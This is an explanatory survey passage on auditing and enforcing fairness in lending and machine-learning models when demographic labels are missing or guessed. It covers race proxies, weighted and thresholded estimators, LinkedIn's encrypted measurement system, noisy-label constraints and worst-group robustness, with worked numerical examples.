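The CFPB used BISG in the case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Later studies tested race proxies on mortgage data and found that they overstated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explained that this error can arise from how an analyst calculates the gap from the proxy's probabilities, even if the probabilities are correct.

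The thresholded estimator assigns an applicant to a group when the probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%, and drops everyone else. The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed instead, keeps everybody and counts each applicant partly in every group. Its approval rate for group u is

μ̂(u) = Σᵢ P(Dᵢ = u | Zᵢ) Ŷᵢ / Σᵢ P(Dᵢ = u | Zᵢ).

An applicant with a 73% chance of belonging to B thus adds 0.73 of a person to B's total and 0.27 to A's.

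The table compares the two for three lenders. The first two lenders come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second. Each lender serves a rich area with 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor area with 30 from A and 70 from B. The thresholded estimator uses a 50% cut-off, so it labels everyone in the rich area A and everyone in the poor area B. Gaps are B's approval rate minus A's, in percentage points.

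| Approval in rich area, A / B | Approval in poor area, A / B | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | −40 | −100 | −40 | −40 only |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | −10 | −46 | −18 | −94 to +14 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | −30 | −54 | −22 | −86 to +6 |

The first lender approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one. Thresholding counts B's 30 successful applicants in the rich area as members of A, and A's 30 unsuccessful applicants in the poor area as members of B. Both mistakes widen the estimated gap, which comes out at −100. That figure cannot be right, because area determines every decision, so the true gap can be calculated from the two files and is −40.

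A stricter cut-off does not fix this, because it drops people in mixed areas. The remaining members of B live where B is most concentrated, and those areas also tend to be poorer. In about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, Chen and colleagues found that thresholding on census-tract shares overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and that higher cut-offs overstated them more. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. A low cut-off did better only because two errors happened to offset each other, and an analyst without labels cannot tell when that will happen.

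The weighted estimator has a single source of error. As the sample grows, its error in group u's approval rate approaches

μ̂(u) − μ(u) → −E[Cov(1(D = u), Ŷ | Z)] / P(D = u),

where 1(D = u) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive in areas where the group's members win approval more often than their neighbours, and the estimator then understates the group's rate. For the second lender, approved members of A make up 49% of applicants in the rich area. If approval were independent of group, they would make up 70% × 73%, or 51.1%. The covariance is therefore −0.021, and it has the same value in the poor area. Dividing by A's half of the applicants and changing the sign gives +0.042. The estimator overstates A's rate by 4.2 points, understates B's by as much, and reports a gap of −18.4 instead of −10.

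The third lender favours A within each area, so the weighted estimator understates the gap while thresholding overstates it. The mortgage data showed the same pattern. Most applicants lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the weighted estimator understated the gaps. This is a drawback for audits, because auditors most want to detect unequal treatment of neighbours. The weighted estimator is still easier to interpret than thresholding. If a lender has good reason to believe that B does worse than A within most areas, it can treat the weighted gap as a minimum.

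The bias also disappears when Z contains every input to the decision model. The decision is then a fixed function of Z, so it cannot covary with group among people with the same Z. A lender auditing its own model knows those inputs, but it doesn't know the share of each group for every combination of income, debt and employment history. The census does not publish these shares, so estimating them requires data on people whose inputs and group are both known.

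### Estimating group rates directly

Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) start from such a sample in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. They use three datasets: one to train the decision model, one that records the model's inputs and the group of some people, and one of unlabelled applicants to audit. Anyone can run the model on the labelled people and compute the gap among them, but the applicants may differ from the labelled people, who perhaps volunteered or applied in another year.

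Fabris and colleagues approach this as a problem of quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is in a set of examples without trying to label each example correctly. The simplest correction shows why the two tasks differ. Suppose a classifier flags 75% of B's members as B and wrongly flags 25% of A's. It flags 47 of our lender's 100 approved applicants. If x is the true share of B among them, then

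0.75x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.47, so x = 0.44.

Among the 100 refused applicants, the classifier flags 53, and the same equation puts B's share at 56%. B therefore has 44 approvals and 56 refusals, and A has 56 and 44. These figures are correct even though the classifier is wrong about one person in four. Using the flags without correction would have given approval rates of 47% for B and 53% for A, halving the gap.

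In experiments, Fabris and colleagues found two methods that estimated demographic disparity precisely but classified individuals poorly, so a company that misused them would learn little about any one person. This answers part of the privacy objection to proxies, although it doesn't formally guarantee privacy. The thresholded and weighted estimators belong to the same family of methods, and other members outperformed both in all five experimental settings, which covered problems such as small samples and populations that change over time.

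The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are about the same for the applicants as for the labelled people, though the share of B may differ between the two datasets. If the classifier correctly identifies 75% of B among the labelled volunteers but only 60% among the applicants, the lender would estimate a gap of 9 points instead of 12. Checking the assumption requires labels for some of the applicants. Quantification therefore lets a lender use a labelled sample to estimate gaps among people without labels, provided it can lawfully hold that sample.

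### Measuring inequality without any groups

All the methods so far begin with a list of groups, but Liu, Usunier and colleagues (2023) do without one in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*. They rely on homophily, people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves. If friends often share an ethnicity or religion, differences in outcome between clusters of friends may reflect differences between ethnic or religious groups.

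Their method first places each person at a point in an abstract space, so that people with ties to each other lie close together. It then scores the similarity of every pair from 0 to 1. Next it replaces each person's outcome with an average over the whole network, in which similar people count for more:

ȳᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ,

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of persons i and j, rescaled so that each person carries the same total weight. The last step applies a standard index from economics to measure how unequal these averages are. If similarity were 1 within each group and 0 between groups, every average would be a group's approval rate, and the index would be the usual measure of inequality between groups.

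Real networks also form around hobbies, schools and employers, and those ties distort the result. Liu, Usunier and colleagues analysed the case of two equal groups with half of all outcomes favourable, which fits our lender. The true index I is then the square of the approval gap, 0.12² = 0.0144. Let p be the strength of the similarity that comes from the groups of interest and q the strength of everything else. Under some further symmetry conditions, the measured index lies between

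(p / (p + q))² I and I + (q / (p + q))² (1 − I).

When the two are equally strong, this lender's 12-point gap could appear as anything from 6 to 51 points. The index also has no sign and no group names, so it cannot show which group is behind or whether the groups are divided by ethnicity, sex or employer.

The experiments mainly used the measure as a target for changing decisions. In a network of American political blogs, where links mostly join blogs of the same party, the researchers gave the favourable outcome to one party only and then redistributed it using the network alone. Inequality between the parties fell from 0.85 to 0.04, but this required changing 32% of the outcomes. The method failed on data from the music service Deezer, where users have few ties and those ties are almost unrelated to gender. It did no better there than a method that equalised outcomes across all individuals,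 and far worse than one with gender labels. A company would need some group labels to know whether its own network resembles the blogs or Deezer.

### LinkedIn's measurement system

LinkedIn has a large social network, but it chose BISG and the weighted estimator to measure racial disparities in its own AI systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes the system. The company had survey answers from only about 6% of its American members, and it first tried to correct statistically for who chooses to answer. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. LinkedIn also rejected a design that stored survey answers with random errors added, because this would have left a lasting table linking members to races.

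The system LinkedIn adopted splits the data between two internal teams. The responsible-AI team uses BISG and the survey answers to estimate the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial and ethnic categories. The product team holds the AI system's scores and the outcomes. The teams need to combine their data without either one seeing a member's identity, race probabilities and outcomes together.

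The system does this mostly through encryption. Each team encrypts its member IDs with its own secret key, and the other team then encrypts them again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member who appears in both tables has the same doubly encrypted ID in each, and the responsible-AI team can join the tables without learning who is in them. It then deletes the IDs. The product team sends its outcomes under homomorphic encryption, which lets the responsible-AI team calculate with them without decrypting them. The responsible-AI team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's race probabilities and adds up the results, and the product team decrypts only the totals. This kind of encryption doesn't support division, so the system computes the numerator and denominator of each fraction separately and multiplies both by the same random number to hide them. The random number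 cancels when the product team divides.

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one person, has a narrower role. LinkedIn applies it to the survey answers before they enter the calculation. The system keeps each answer with a probability of about 95% and otherwise swaps it for one of the other five categories, so even someone who compared the results of many runs could not be certain what a member had answered. The privacy parameter, ε = 4.5, means that a recorded answer can be up to about 90 times as likely under one true answer as under another. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this value is high for a safeguard used alone, and they also rely on encryption, prompt deletion and minimum group sizes. The system also lowers any race probability above 82.5%, because a near-certain value could reveal that a member had answered the survey.

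Airbnb and Meta built related systems earlier. According to Osoba and colleagues, Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures racial gaps in how often hosts accept bookings. It uses an outside partner to estimate demographics and makes each record indistinguishable from several others. Meta's Variance Reduction System, which addresses who sees certain ads, also uses BISG but adds random noise to the totals rather than to individual records.

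None of this protection makes the race probabilities more accurate. LinkedIn's calculation is the weighted estimator of Chen and colleagues run under encryption, so it has the same bias whenever members of different groups fare differently within the same surname and area. The company's main validation could not have revealed this bias because its researchers generated the race probabilities independently of the outcomes, and the estimator is unbiased under that condition. The validation did show that the encrypted arithmetic works. The researchers created 40,000 artificial searches with known gaps in candidate quality between adjacent ranks, and the encrypted calculation recovered every gap to within 0.0003.

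A second check compared BISG's probabilities with the survey answers. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the fit. Replacing location with first names improved the overall fit slightly but worsened it for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept the standard version. This check covers only members who answered the survey, and they differ from other members. In an earlier analysis of survey respondents, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs. The new system estimated 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of American members. White members lead by a similar margin in both, but the estimates for the random sample are about 11 points lower.

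LinkedIn has reported two measurements from live products, and both found low bias. In the first, researchers checked whether members a system ranked just below a candidate from another group later proved to be the better match, which would suggest that the system had ranked them too low. To get enough pairs to compare, the researchers merged Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group. They found no statistically significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places, but merging the groups could have hidden opposite effects for, say, Black and Hispanic members.

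The second measurement compared the quality of recommendations received by viewers in each of the six categories. The confidence intervals for all groups overlapped, which LinkedIn treats as meaning there is no significant disparity. This rule is lenient, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. Oddly, every group's quality score was below 80% of the average for the full test data, which suggests that the members in the measurement were not typical. The researchers think this is probably because the system leaves out members abroad and in certain states with stricter privacy laws.

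Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated their BISG race estimates to LinkedIn's membership, and that their confidence intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the race probabilities. Many members also have names and addresses that don't clearly indicate one group. These members count almost equally towards every group's average, which pulls the measured gaps towards zero. If everyone had the same probabilities, every group would have the same average whatever the true gap. A finding of low bias is therefore weaker evidence than a finding of high bias would have been.

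The system also depends on census tables of surnames and places and on racial categories that people across the country recognise. The European Union has no equivalent. Its member states collect different data, and the divisions that matter, such as Roma descent, religion or migration status, vary by country. A European company could reuse the encryption, but it would need another source for the group probabilities.

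## Can a parity constraint be enforced with guessed or partial labels?

LinkedIn used its race probabilities only to measure gaps. A lender that wants to close its 12-point approval gap has to put guesses like these into training, where the model adapts to them. Training under a demographic-parity constraint means solving

minimise the average loss, subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | D = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | D = B)| ≤ ε,

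where ε is the gap the lender will tolerate. A common algorithm adds the excess gap to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ. It adjusts the model to reduce the total, raises λ if the gap is still above ε, and repeats. The group label matters only where the algorithm computes the gap. A lender without labels can therefore run the same algorithm on a proxy, and a lender with some labels can run it on the labelled records. Either way the algorithm may finish with a gap below ε, but that gap is between guessed groups, or among the people who answered a question.

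### From the guessed gap to the real one

Suppose a proxy puts each applicant in group A or group B. Let p be the share of people it puts in B who really belong there, and let q be the same share for A. Suppose also that, within each real group, the people it misplaces win approval as often as the people it places correctly. If the real approval rates are r_A and r_B, the rates in the guessed groups are mixtures of the two:

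guessed B: p r_B + (1 − p) r_A

guessed A: (1 − q) r_B + q r_A

Subtracting one from the other gives

guessed gap = (p + q − 1) × (r_B − r_A).

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the factor is 0.6, so the lender's gap of −12 points measures −7.2 between the guessed groups. A constraint that allows a 3-point gap between the guessed groups allows a gap of 3 / 0.6 = 5 points between the real ones. A lender that wants a real gap of at most 3 points must set the tolerance at 1.8 points. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, credit Lamy and colleagues with showing that tightening the tolerance is enough when there are two groups.

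The factor depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on the proxy. If a proxy correctly labels 75% of each group and the groups are equally large, the factor is 0.5 and a 3-point tolerance allows a 6-point gap. If B instead makes up 100 of 1,000 applicants, the same proxy labels 75 members of B and 225 members of A as B. Then p is only 0.25, q is 0.96, and the same tolerance allows a 14-point gap.

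If p + q = 1, the proxy carries no information and the guessed gap is zero for any model that meets the assumption. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) illustrates this with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. The researchers corrupted the race labels to levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%, then chose a separate cut-off for each guessed group. Fairness between the real groups was high at both ends of this range and lower in between. A proxy that is always wrong works as well as a perfect one because it only swaps the names of the two groups, which makes the factor −1.

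### When mistakes depend on the decision

The formula can fail badly if the people the proxy misclassifies differ from the rest of their group. Suppose the lender guesses that everyone in North belongs to B and everyone in South to A, which is right for 75% of each area. Its model also takes steady employment as an input, and it approves exactly the people who have a steady job.

| | North, steady job | North, no steady job | South, steady job | South, no steady job |
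|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Group B | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The model approves 50 of 100 applicants in each area, so the gap computed from the guessed labels is zero. The true approval rates are 75% for A and 25% for B. All members of A in North have steady jobs, while a third of the members of A in South do not, so the proxy's errors are strongly correlated with the decision.

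This danger is greater in training than in an audit. An auditor needs the assumption to hold for one finished model, but a training algorithm searches through many models for one with a low loss and a small gap under the guessed labels. If steady jobs predict repayment, the algorithm may well choose the rule in the table.

Even random mistakes in the guessed labels can leave much of the real gap in place when the model uses the guess as an input. The earlier lender approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B, but the rates looked like 53% and 47% through a proxy that misplaced a random quarter of each group. The lender closes the gap between the guessed groups by raising the approval rate by 3 points for people guessed to be in B and lowering it by 3 points for people guessed to be in A. But a quarter of A gets the increase and a quarter of B gets the cut, so the real rates become 54.5% and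 45.5%, which leaves 9 of the original 12 points.

Wang, Guo and colleagues give a bound that holds however the proxy's mistakes relate to the decisions. If every guessed group has the same approval rate as the whole population, each real group's rate is within γ of that overall rate. γ is the total variation distance between the data in the guessed group and in the real one, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. When a guessed group is as large as the real one, γ is at most the share of real members the proxy puts in the wrong group. In the North and South example that share is 25% and the overall rate is 50%, so the real rates must lie between 25% and 75%. The steady-job rule reaches both limits, so no tighter bound is possible from these facts alone.

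Guessed labels can still help in practice. The 2025 study of corrupted labels also used real proxy labels for gender, which three models inferred from the Twitter posts of 736 politicians. The task was to predict each politician's party, and the study measured fairness by dividing the lower gender group's rate of favourable predictions by the higher group's. Without any correction, the ratio was 0.52. The best of six standard methods raised it to 0.733 with inferred gender and to 0.939 with true gender. Inferred labels therefore gave about half the improvement that true labels did, but the ratio stayed below 0.8, a common rule of thumb for non-discrimination.

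The researchers advise using a proxy only if it is at least 75% accurate. That threshold is a weak guide because the same 75% accuracy can allow a 6-point or a 14-point gap depending on the size of the groups, and a 50-point gap if the proxy's mistakes depend on the decision. The simulations could not test the last case because the researchers mislabeled people at random within each group.

### Constraints that allow for the proxy's errors

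A lender can also require parity for every true grouping that could be consistent with its proxy. Wang, Guo and colleagues give two ways to do this. Their DRO method requires the constraint to hold for the worst distribution within distance γ of each guessed group's data. Their "soft assignments" method uses more detailed knowledge of the proxy's errors. If 75% of the people guessed to be in B really belong there, it considers every way of spreading that 75% over approved and refused applicants, and over good payers and defaulters, and requires the constraint to hold in the worst case. Kallus and colleagues computed these ranges for audits, and here they are imposed as limits during training.

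If the error rates are right, any model that meets such a constraint also meets it for the real groups. However, a useful model that meets it may not exist. With the two areas above and a tolerance of zero, the only models that qualify are one that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody. Even a lottery fails, because the method takes into account only who was approved, and the winners could have mostly belonged to A.

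In the experiments, the constraint reduced accuracy more when the proxy had more errors. One task was to predict which Americans in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. The constraint required the true-positive rate for each of three race groups to be no more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate. With true race labels, the error rate was 14.6% with the constraint and 14.5% without it. Wang, Guo and colleagues then changed a randomly chosen share of the race labels.

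| Race labels changed | Error rate, DRO | Error rate, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% |

On average, both robust methods met the constraint for the real groups or missed it by less than half a point. Ordinary constrained training on the changed labels kept its error rate close to 14.6%, but its violations for the real groups grew as the labels got worse. The models used the changed label as an input, so even random label errors increased the violations. At 50% label noise, the robust methods had lost most of their value, because a rule that predicts a low income for everybody is wrong about 24% of the time and has equal true-positive rates of zero.

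The guarantee also applies more to the constraint than to the algorithm. Wang, Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of soft assignments gets close to the best permissible model, but that version requires a step that may be computationally intractable, and it returns a random mixture of models. Their experiments used a practical version that the proof doesn't cover. However, they used true labels only to estimate the proxy's error rates and chose all other settings with the robust constraints, so a lender with a small labelled sample could do the same. That sample must resemble the lender's applicants, or the error rates will be wrong.

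For equalised odds, the factor p + q − 1 applies separately among good payers and among defaulters, with p and q measured within each. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023) drop the assumption behind this factor. They calculate the largest equalised-odds violation possible given a proxy's errors, then adjust a finished model to minimise that worst case. Equalising the odds between guessed groups minimises the worst case only in some cases.

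### Proxies built for a particular set of models

The area proxy failed because it was wrong about the make-up of the people whom the model approved. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, design proxies to avoid exactly this. They imagine one team that has group labels and builds a proxy, and other teams that have no labels and use the proxy to train models under a constraint. The proxy gives each person a number ẑ(X) in place of the true label z, which is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others. For demographic parity, it must satisfy

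E[z h(X)] / E[z] ≈ E[ẑ(X) h(X)] / E[ẑ(X)]

for every model h that the other teams might choose, where h(X) is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The left side is the group's true approval rate and the right side is the estimate. If they never differ by more than α, a limit on the estimated gap also limits the true gap, with at most 2α of slack.

In the steady-job example, such a proxy would give each applicant the share of B among people with the same area and job status. In North, that share is 0.5 for people with steady jobs and 1 for those without. In South, the shares are 0 and 0.5. The estimated approval rate for B is then (50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 25%, which is correct, so the algorithm can detect the gap it has to close. The proxy can still be poor at identifying an individual's group, and for a Northerner with a steady job it is no better than a coin toss. It only has to be right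 on average within each set of people that some model might approve, a property called multiaccuracy.

For parity, the probability of belonging to the group given all the features is always a perfect proxy of this kind. Learning that probability exactly can take an impractical amount of data, but Diana and colleagues show that multiaccuracy for a chosen set of models is much easier to learn. Their main results concern equal error rates, which are harder because whether a model is wrong about somebody also depends on the outcome. A perfect proxy for equal error rates exists if group and outcome are independent given the features. To learn a workable one, the team with labels must either have examples of the outcomes that other teams will predict or assume that those outcomes follow rules from a limited, known set.

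The guarantee holds only while the set of models the lender can train stays the same. If the lender later adds overdraft history to its inputs, it can train models for which nobody has checked the proxy, and the team with labels would have to build a new proxy.

Multiaccuracy can also serve as the fairness requirement for the lender's own score. It then means that the score S has an average error near zero in every group. Multicalibration requires this even among people with the same score, and so implies sufficiency. Bharti and colleagues (2025) showed that proxies yield upper bounds on violations of both. For multiaccuracy, the reasoning takes one line. Replacing the real group B with the guessed one changes the total error only through the people whom the proxy misplaces, so

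|E[(S − Y) 1(D = B)]| ≤ |E[(S − Y) 1(D̂ = B)]| + E[|S − Y| 1(D̂ ≠ D)],

where D̂ is the guessed group. The last term shrinks when the score becomes more accurate, even if the proxy stays the same. Parity offers no such help, since an accurate model can have a large parity gap.

If a lender knows p and q, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, it can correct the guessed gap by dividing it by p + q − 1. The proxy need not be accurate, and Zhu and colleagues (2023) recommend deliberately weak proxies for measuring fairness because these expose less about each person. Their method estimates the error rates from how often three proxies agree. This requires the proxies to err independently of one another within each group, so three proxies based on the same surname would not work. Dividing by a small factor also magnifies chance variation. With a factor of 0.2, a sampling error of 1 point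 in the guessed gap becomes 5 points in the corrected one, and a training algorithm would then be fitting noise.

### Labels for some of the records

When only some applicants have stated their group, the lender can apply the constraint to them alone and use data from all applicants to learn who repays. If the labelled applicants are a random sample, the gap in approval rates between their groups is an unbiased estimate of the gap among all applicants. With approval rates near 50%, the standard error of this estimate is about 3 percentage points with 500 labelled applicants in each group and 1 point with 5,000.

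If the sample is not random, the constraint can do harm. In the earlier example of selective response, group B was 5 points ahead among the applicants who answered but 12 points behind in reality. Enforcing parity among those who answered would lower B's approval rate.

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a training method works as labels are removed at random. The method, FairSplit, divides a neural network's internal features into two sets. It trains one set to have as little statistical dependence on the group as possible and passes only that set to the final classifier. The task, CelebA-A, is to predict whether annotators rated a celebrity's photograph as attractive, and the groups are men and women. The table gives the parity gap in points and the average precision, a measure of predictive accuracy (higher is better).

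| Gender labels in training | Parity gap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 82.8 |
| 30% wrong | 53.1 | 85.5 |
| None used (ERM) | 52.8 | 84.5 |

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs, so even when 70% of the labels are missing, tens of thousands should remain, which is plenty for measuring a gap. The more likely problem is that FairSplit uses unlabelled photographs only to learn the main task, so as more labels go missing, more of the training optimizes for accuracy alone. Shkabrii and colleagues leave a better use of unlabelled examples to future work.

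Wrong labels did more damage than missing ones. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, the measured covariance between the features and gender falls to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its true size. FairSplit's penalty depends on the square of such quantities, so it falls to 16% of its true size. A model whose features don't depend on gender would still satisfy the constraint, but the penalty may be too weak to push training towards such a model.

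The table also suggests that, for this method and task, filling in missing labels with a proxy helps only if the proxy is right more than about two-thirds of the time. Suppose 30% of the labels are missing at random and the lender fills them in with a proxy that is wrong a third of the time, also at random. Then 10% of all labels are wrong, and the gap is 28.3 points, compared with 28.0 if the lender leaves the blanks alone.

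Some recent methods estimate missing group labels and account for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes FDVAE, which separates features related to the group from other features and uses the group-related ones to estimate each missing label. Like the weighted estimator of Chen and colleagues, it then counts people partly in each group. Training the label estimates and the decisions together could let the network shrink the measured gap by moving people between groups instead of changing decisions. FDVAE prevents this by blocking the fairness penalty from altering the label estimates.

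In tests that hid between 10% and 40% of the gender labels, depending on the group, FDVAE had the smallest parity gap on all three datasets. On the census income data, the gap was 6.8 points, against 8.4 for the next-best method. But most of the other methods received no group labels, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the guesses helped. FDVAE guessed only 62% to 70% of the missing labels correctly, which is around the break-even point in the FairSplit test. A comparison with the same method trained on only the known labels would have been more informative.

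Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, enforce the constraint only on people whose group they can predict with confidence. They measure confidence by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the predictions vary. They reason that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose features do not reveal their group. In experiments on five datasets, this method balanced fairness and accuracy better than ordinary proxies, and on most of them it also did better than constraints based on true labels.

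However, parity among the people a lender can confidently label does not guarantee parity for everyone. Suppose the lender can confidently label 80% of B but only 20% of A. It approves 40% of the people it can label and 60% of the others, with no difference between A and B within either set. Overall, it approves 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% of B and 56% of A, so the 12-point gap is back. Kenfack and colleagues assume that a small sample with both outcomes and true groups is available to measure the remaining gap.

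### Groups found by clustering

A lender with no labels and no proxy for a named group can still use an algorithm to cluster its applicants and enforce parity between the clusters. This protects the real groups only as far as the clusters match them. If p and q are both 0.55, a 3-point tolerance between clusters allows a 30-point gap between groups, assuming unrelated mistakes. Without labels, the lender can't calculate p and q, and its clusters may separate homeowners from tenants rather than the groups it wants to protect.

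Clustering on features works only if the features vary with group membership more than with anything else. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, point out that nothing ensures that the clusters overlap much with the groups, and propose using the model's gradients as well. For each training example, they multiply the features from the network's last hidden layer by the size of the prediction error. Examples with similar products become neighbours in a graph, and neighbours receive similar weights in training. This method needs both features and errors to vary with the group. A group that the model rejects too often, but predicts as accurately as any other, would be hard to detect from the errors.

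Luo and colleagues present a theorem that gradients carry more information about the group than features do. However, the proof assumes that the product of features and error preserves the information in both. A small product can come from a small feature or a small error, so the argument supports using features and error as two separate quantities, but not multiplying them.

Their gradient method aims to help the worst-off group and does not impose parity, but they also report gaps in equalised odds, summed over all pairs of groups. On COMPAS, their method reduced the total from 42.1 to 29.1, while overall performance dropped from 64.3 to 57.2. A competing method that clusters features and rebalances the data reduced the total to 33.7. On hospital records, the total was 29.3 with no correction, 30.0 with the competing method and 19.0 with the gradient method. On the remaining dataset, the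 "protected attributes" were four anonymised columns that the researchers picked with a statistical test, so that result may have nothing to do with demographic groups.

Training in these experiments stopped when accuracy for the worst-performing group in the validation data had not improved for 20 passes. Measuring that accuracy requires true group labels. Although the method trained without these labels, the experiments used them to choose which version of the model to keep, so a lender without them could not repeat the procedure.

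Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, sort people by how confident a simple model is about them. On COMPAS, racial differences in error rates were at most 13 points where confidence was below 0.6, and 35 to 37 points where it was above 0.8. Their system, Reckoner, therefore trains one classifier on the uncertain cases and repeatedly blends it into the main one. It also adds learned noise to the inputs. On census incomes, Reckoner's parity gap was 9.8 points, compared with 12.2 for a DRO method that also had no group labels. But a version without the blending had a gap of 9.1 points and slightly higher accuracy, so the confidence pattern can't explain the improvement there.

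On COMPAS, Reckoner still left a parity gap of 20.7 points. Neither Reckoner nor the gradient method has a setting that corresponds to ε, so a lender can use them to try to reduce the gap but cannot require it to be at most 3 points.

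## Can the worst-off group be protected when nobody knows who is in it?

A lender with no group labels and no usable proxy cannot require equal approval rates, but it can try to stop its model from doing very badly in any group above a chosen size, whoever belongs to it. Limiting the largest losses also limits the average loss inside any large group, just as pooled data already put an upper bound on any group's error rate.

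The goal of protecting the worst-off group rests on the philosopher John Rawls's view that a fair arrangement makes that group as well off as possible. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply this view to machine learning, with accuracy as the resource to distribute. On this view, error rates of 20% and 10% in two groups are better than 25% in both, whereas parity favors the equal rates.

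### Group DRO when the labels exist

With labels, the lender can pursue this goal directly. Group DRO looks for the model θ that solves

minimise over θ the largest of E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | D = g] over all groups g,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. In practice, training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have high loss and then improves the model on the reweighted data.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests this method on large networks using Waterbirds, a dataset built for the purpose, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a network can learn to treat a male face as evidence of dark hair. The table gives accuracy on new pictures for the combination of attribute and label where the network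 does worst.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, group DRO did not improve results for blond men. A large network can memorise its training set, and once it gets every training picture right, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. The failures appear only on new pictures. A strong penalty or stopping training early prevents memorisation, so the network gets some training pictures wrong. ERM then concentrates these errors in the small groups, which group DRO avoids.

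Even then, a low training loss guarantees less about test performance for a small group than for a large one. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the user chooses. Methods without labels have the same problem but cannot make this correction, because n is unknown.

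### A bound for every large group

Without group labels, the lender can focus on the worst-off individuals instead of the worst-off group. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss among the fraction α of people with the highest losses. Suppose ten applicants have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The average is 0.4, but CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean of the two highest losses, which is 1.1. No group of two or more of these applicants can have an average loss above 1.1.

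The general proof uses another way of writing the same quantity:

CVaR_α = the minimum over η of { η + E[(ℓ − η)₊] / α },

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the part of the loss above η, or zero if the loss is below it. The best η is the loss that separates the worst α share from the rest. Now take any group G whose share π of the population is at least α. For every η,

E[ℓ | G] ≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊ | G], because no loss exceeds η plus its excess over η;

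≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊] / π, because the group's total excess cannot be larger than the population's;

≤ η + E[(ℓ − η)₊] / α, because π is at least α.

Choosing the η that minimizes the last line turns it into CVaR_α, so the group's mean loss is at most CVaR_α. The proof doesn't depend on who is in G, so the bound holds for any group that makes up at least α of the population, whether that is women, Catholics, tenants under 30 or a group nobody has thought of. The lender has to supply only α instead of group labels.

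The lender can get very little in return. Suppose its model is wrong about 12% of applicants and it sets α = 0.2. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0, the worst 200 losses among 1,000 applicants consist of 120 errors and 80 correct decisions, so CVaR is 120/200, or 60%. The lender can promise that no group of 200 or more has an error rate above 60%. It can't promise a lower limit, because all 120 errors could fall in one such group. To promise at most 20%, it would have to cut its overall error rate to 4%.

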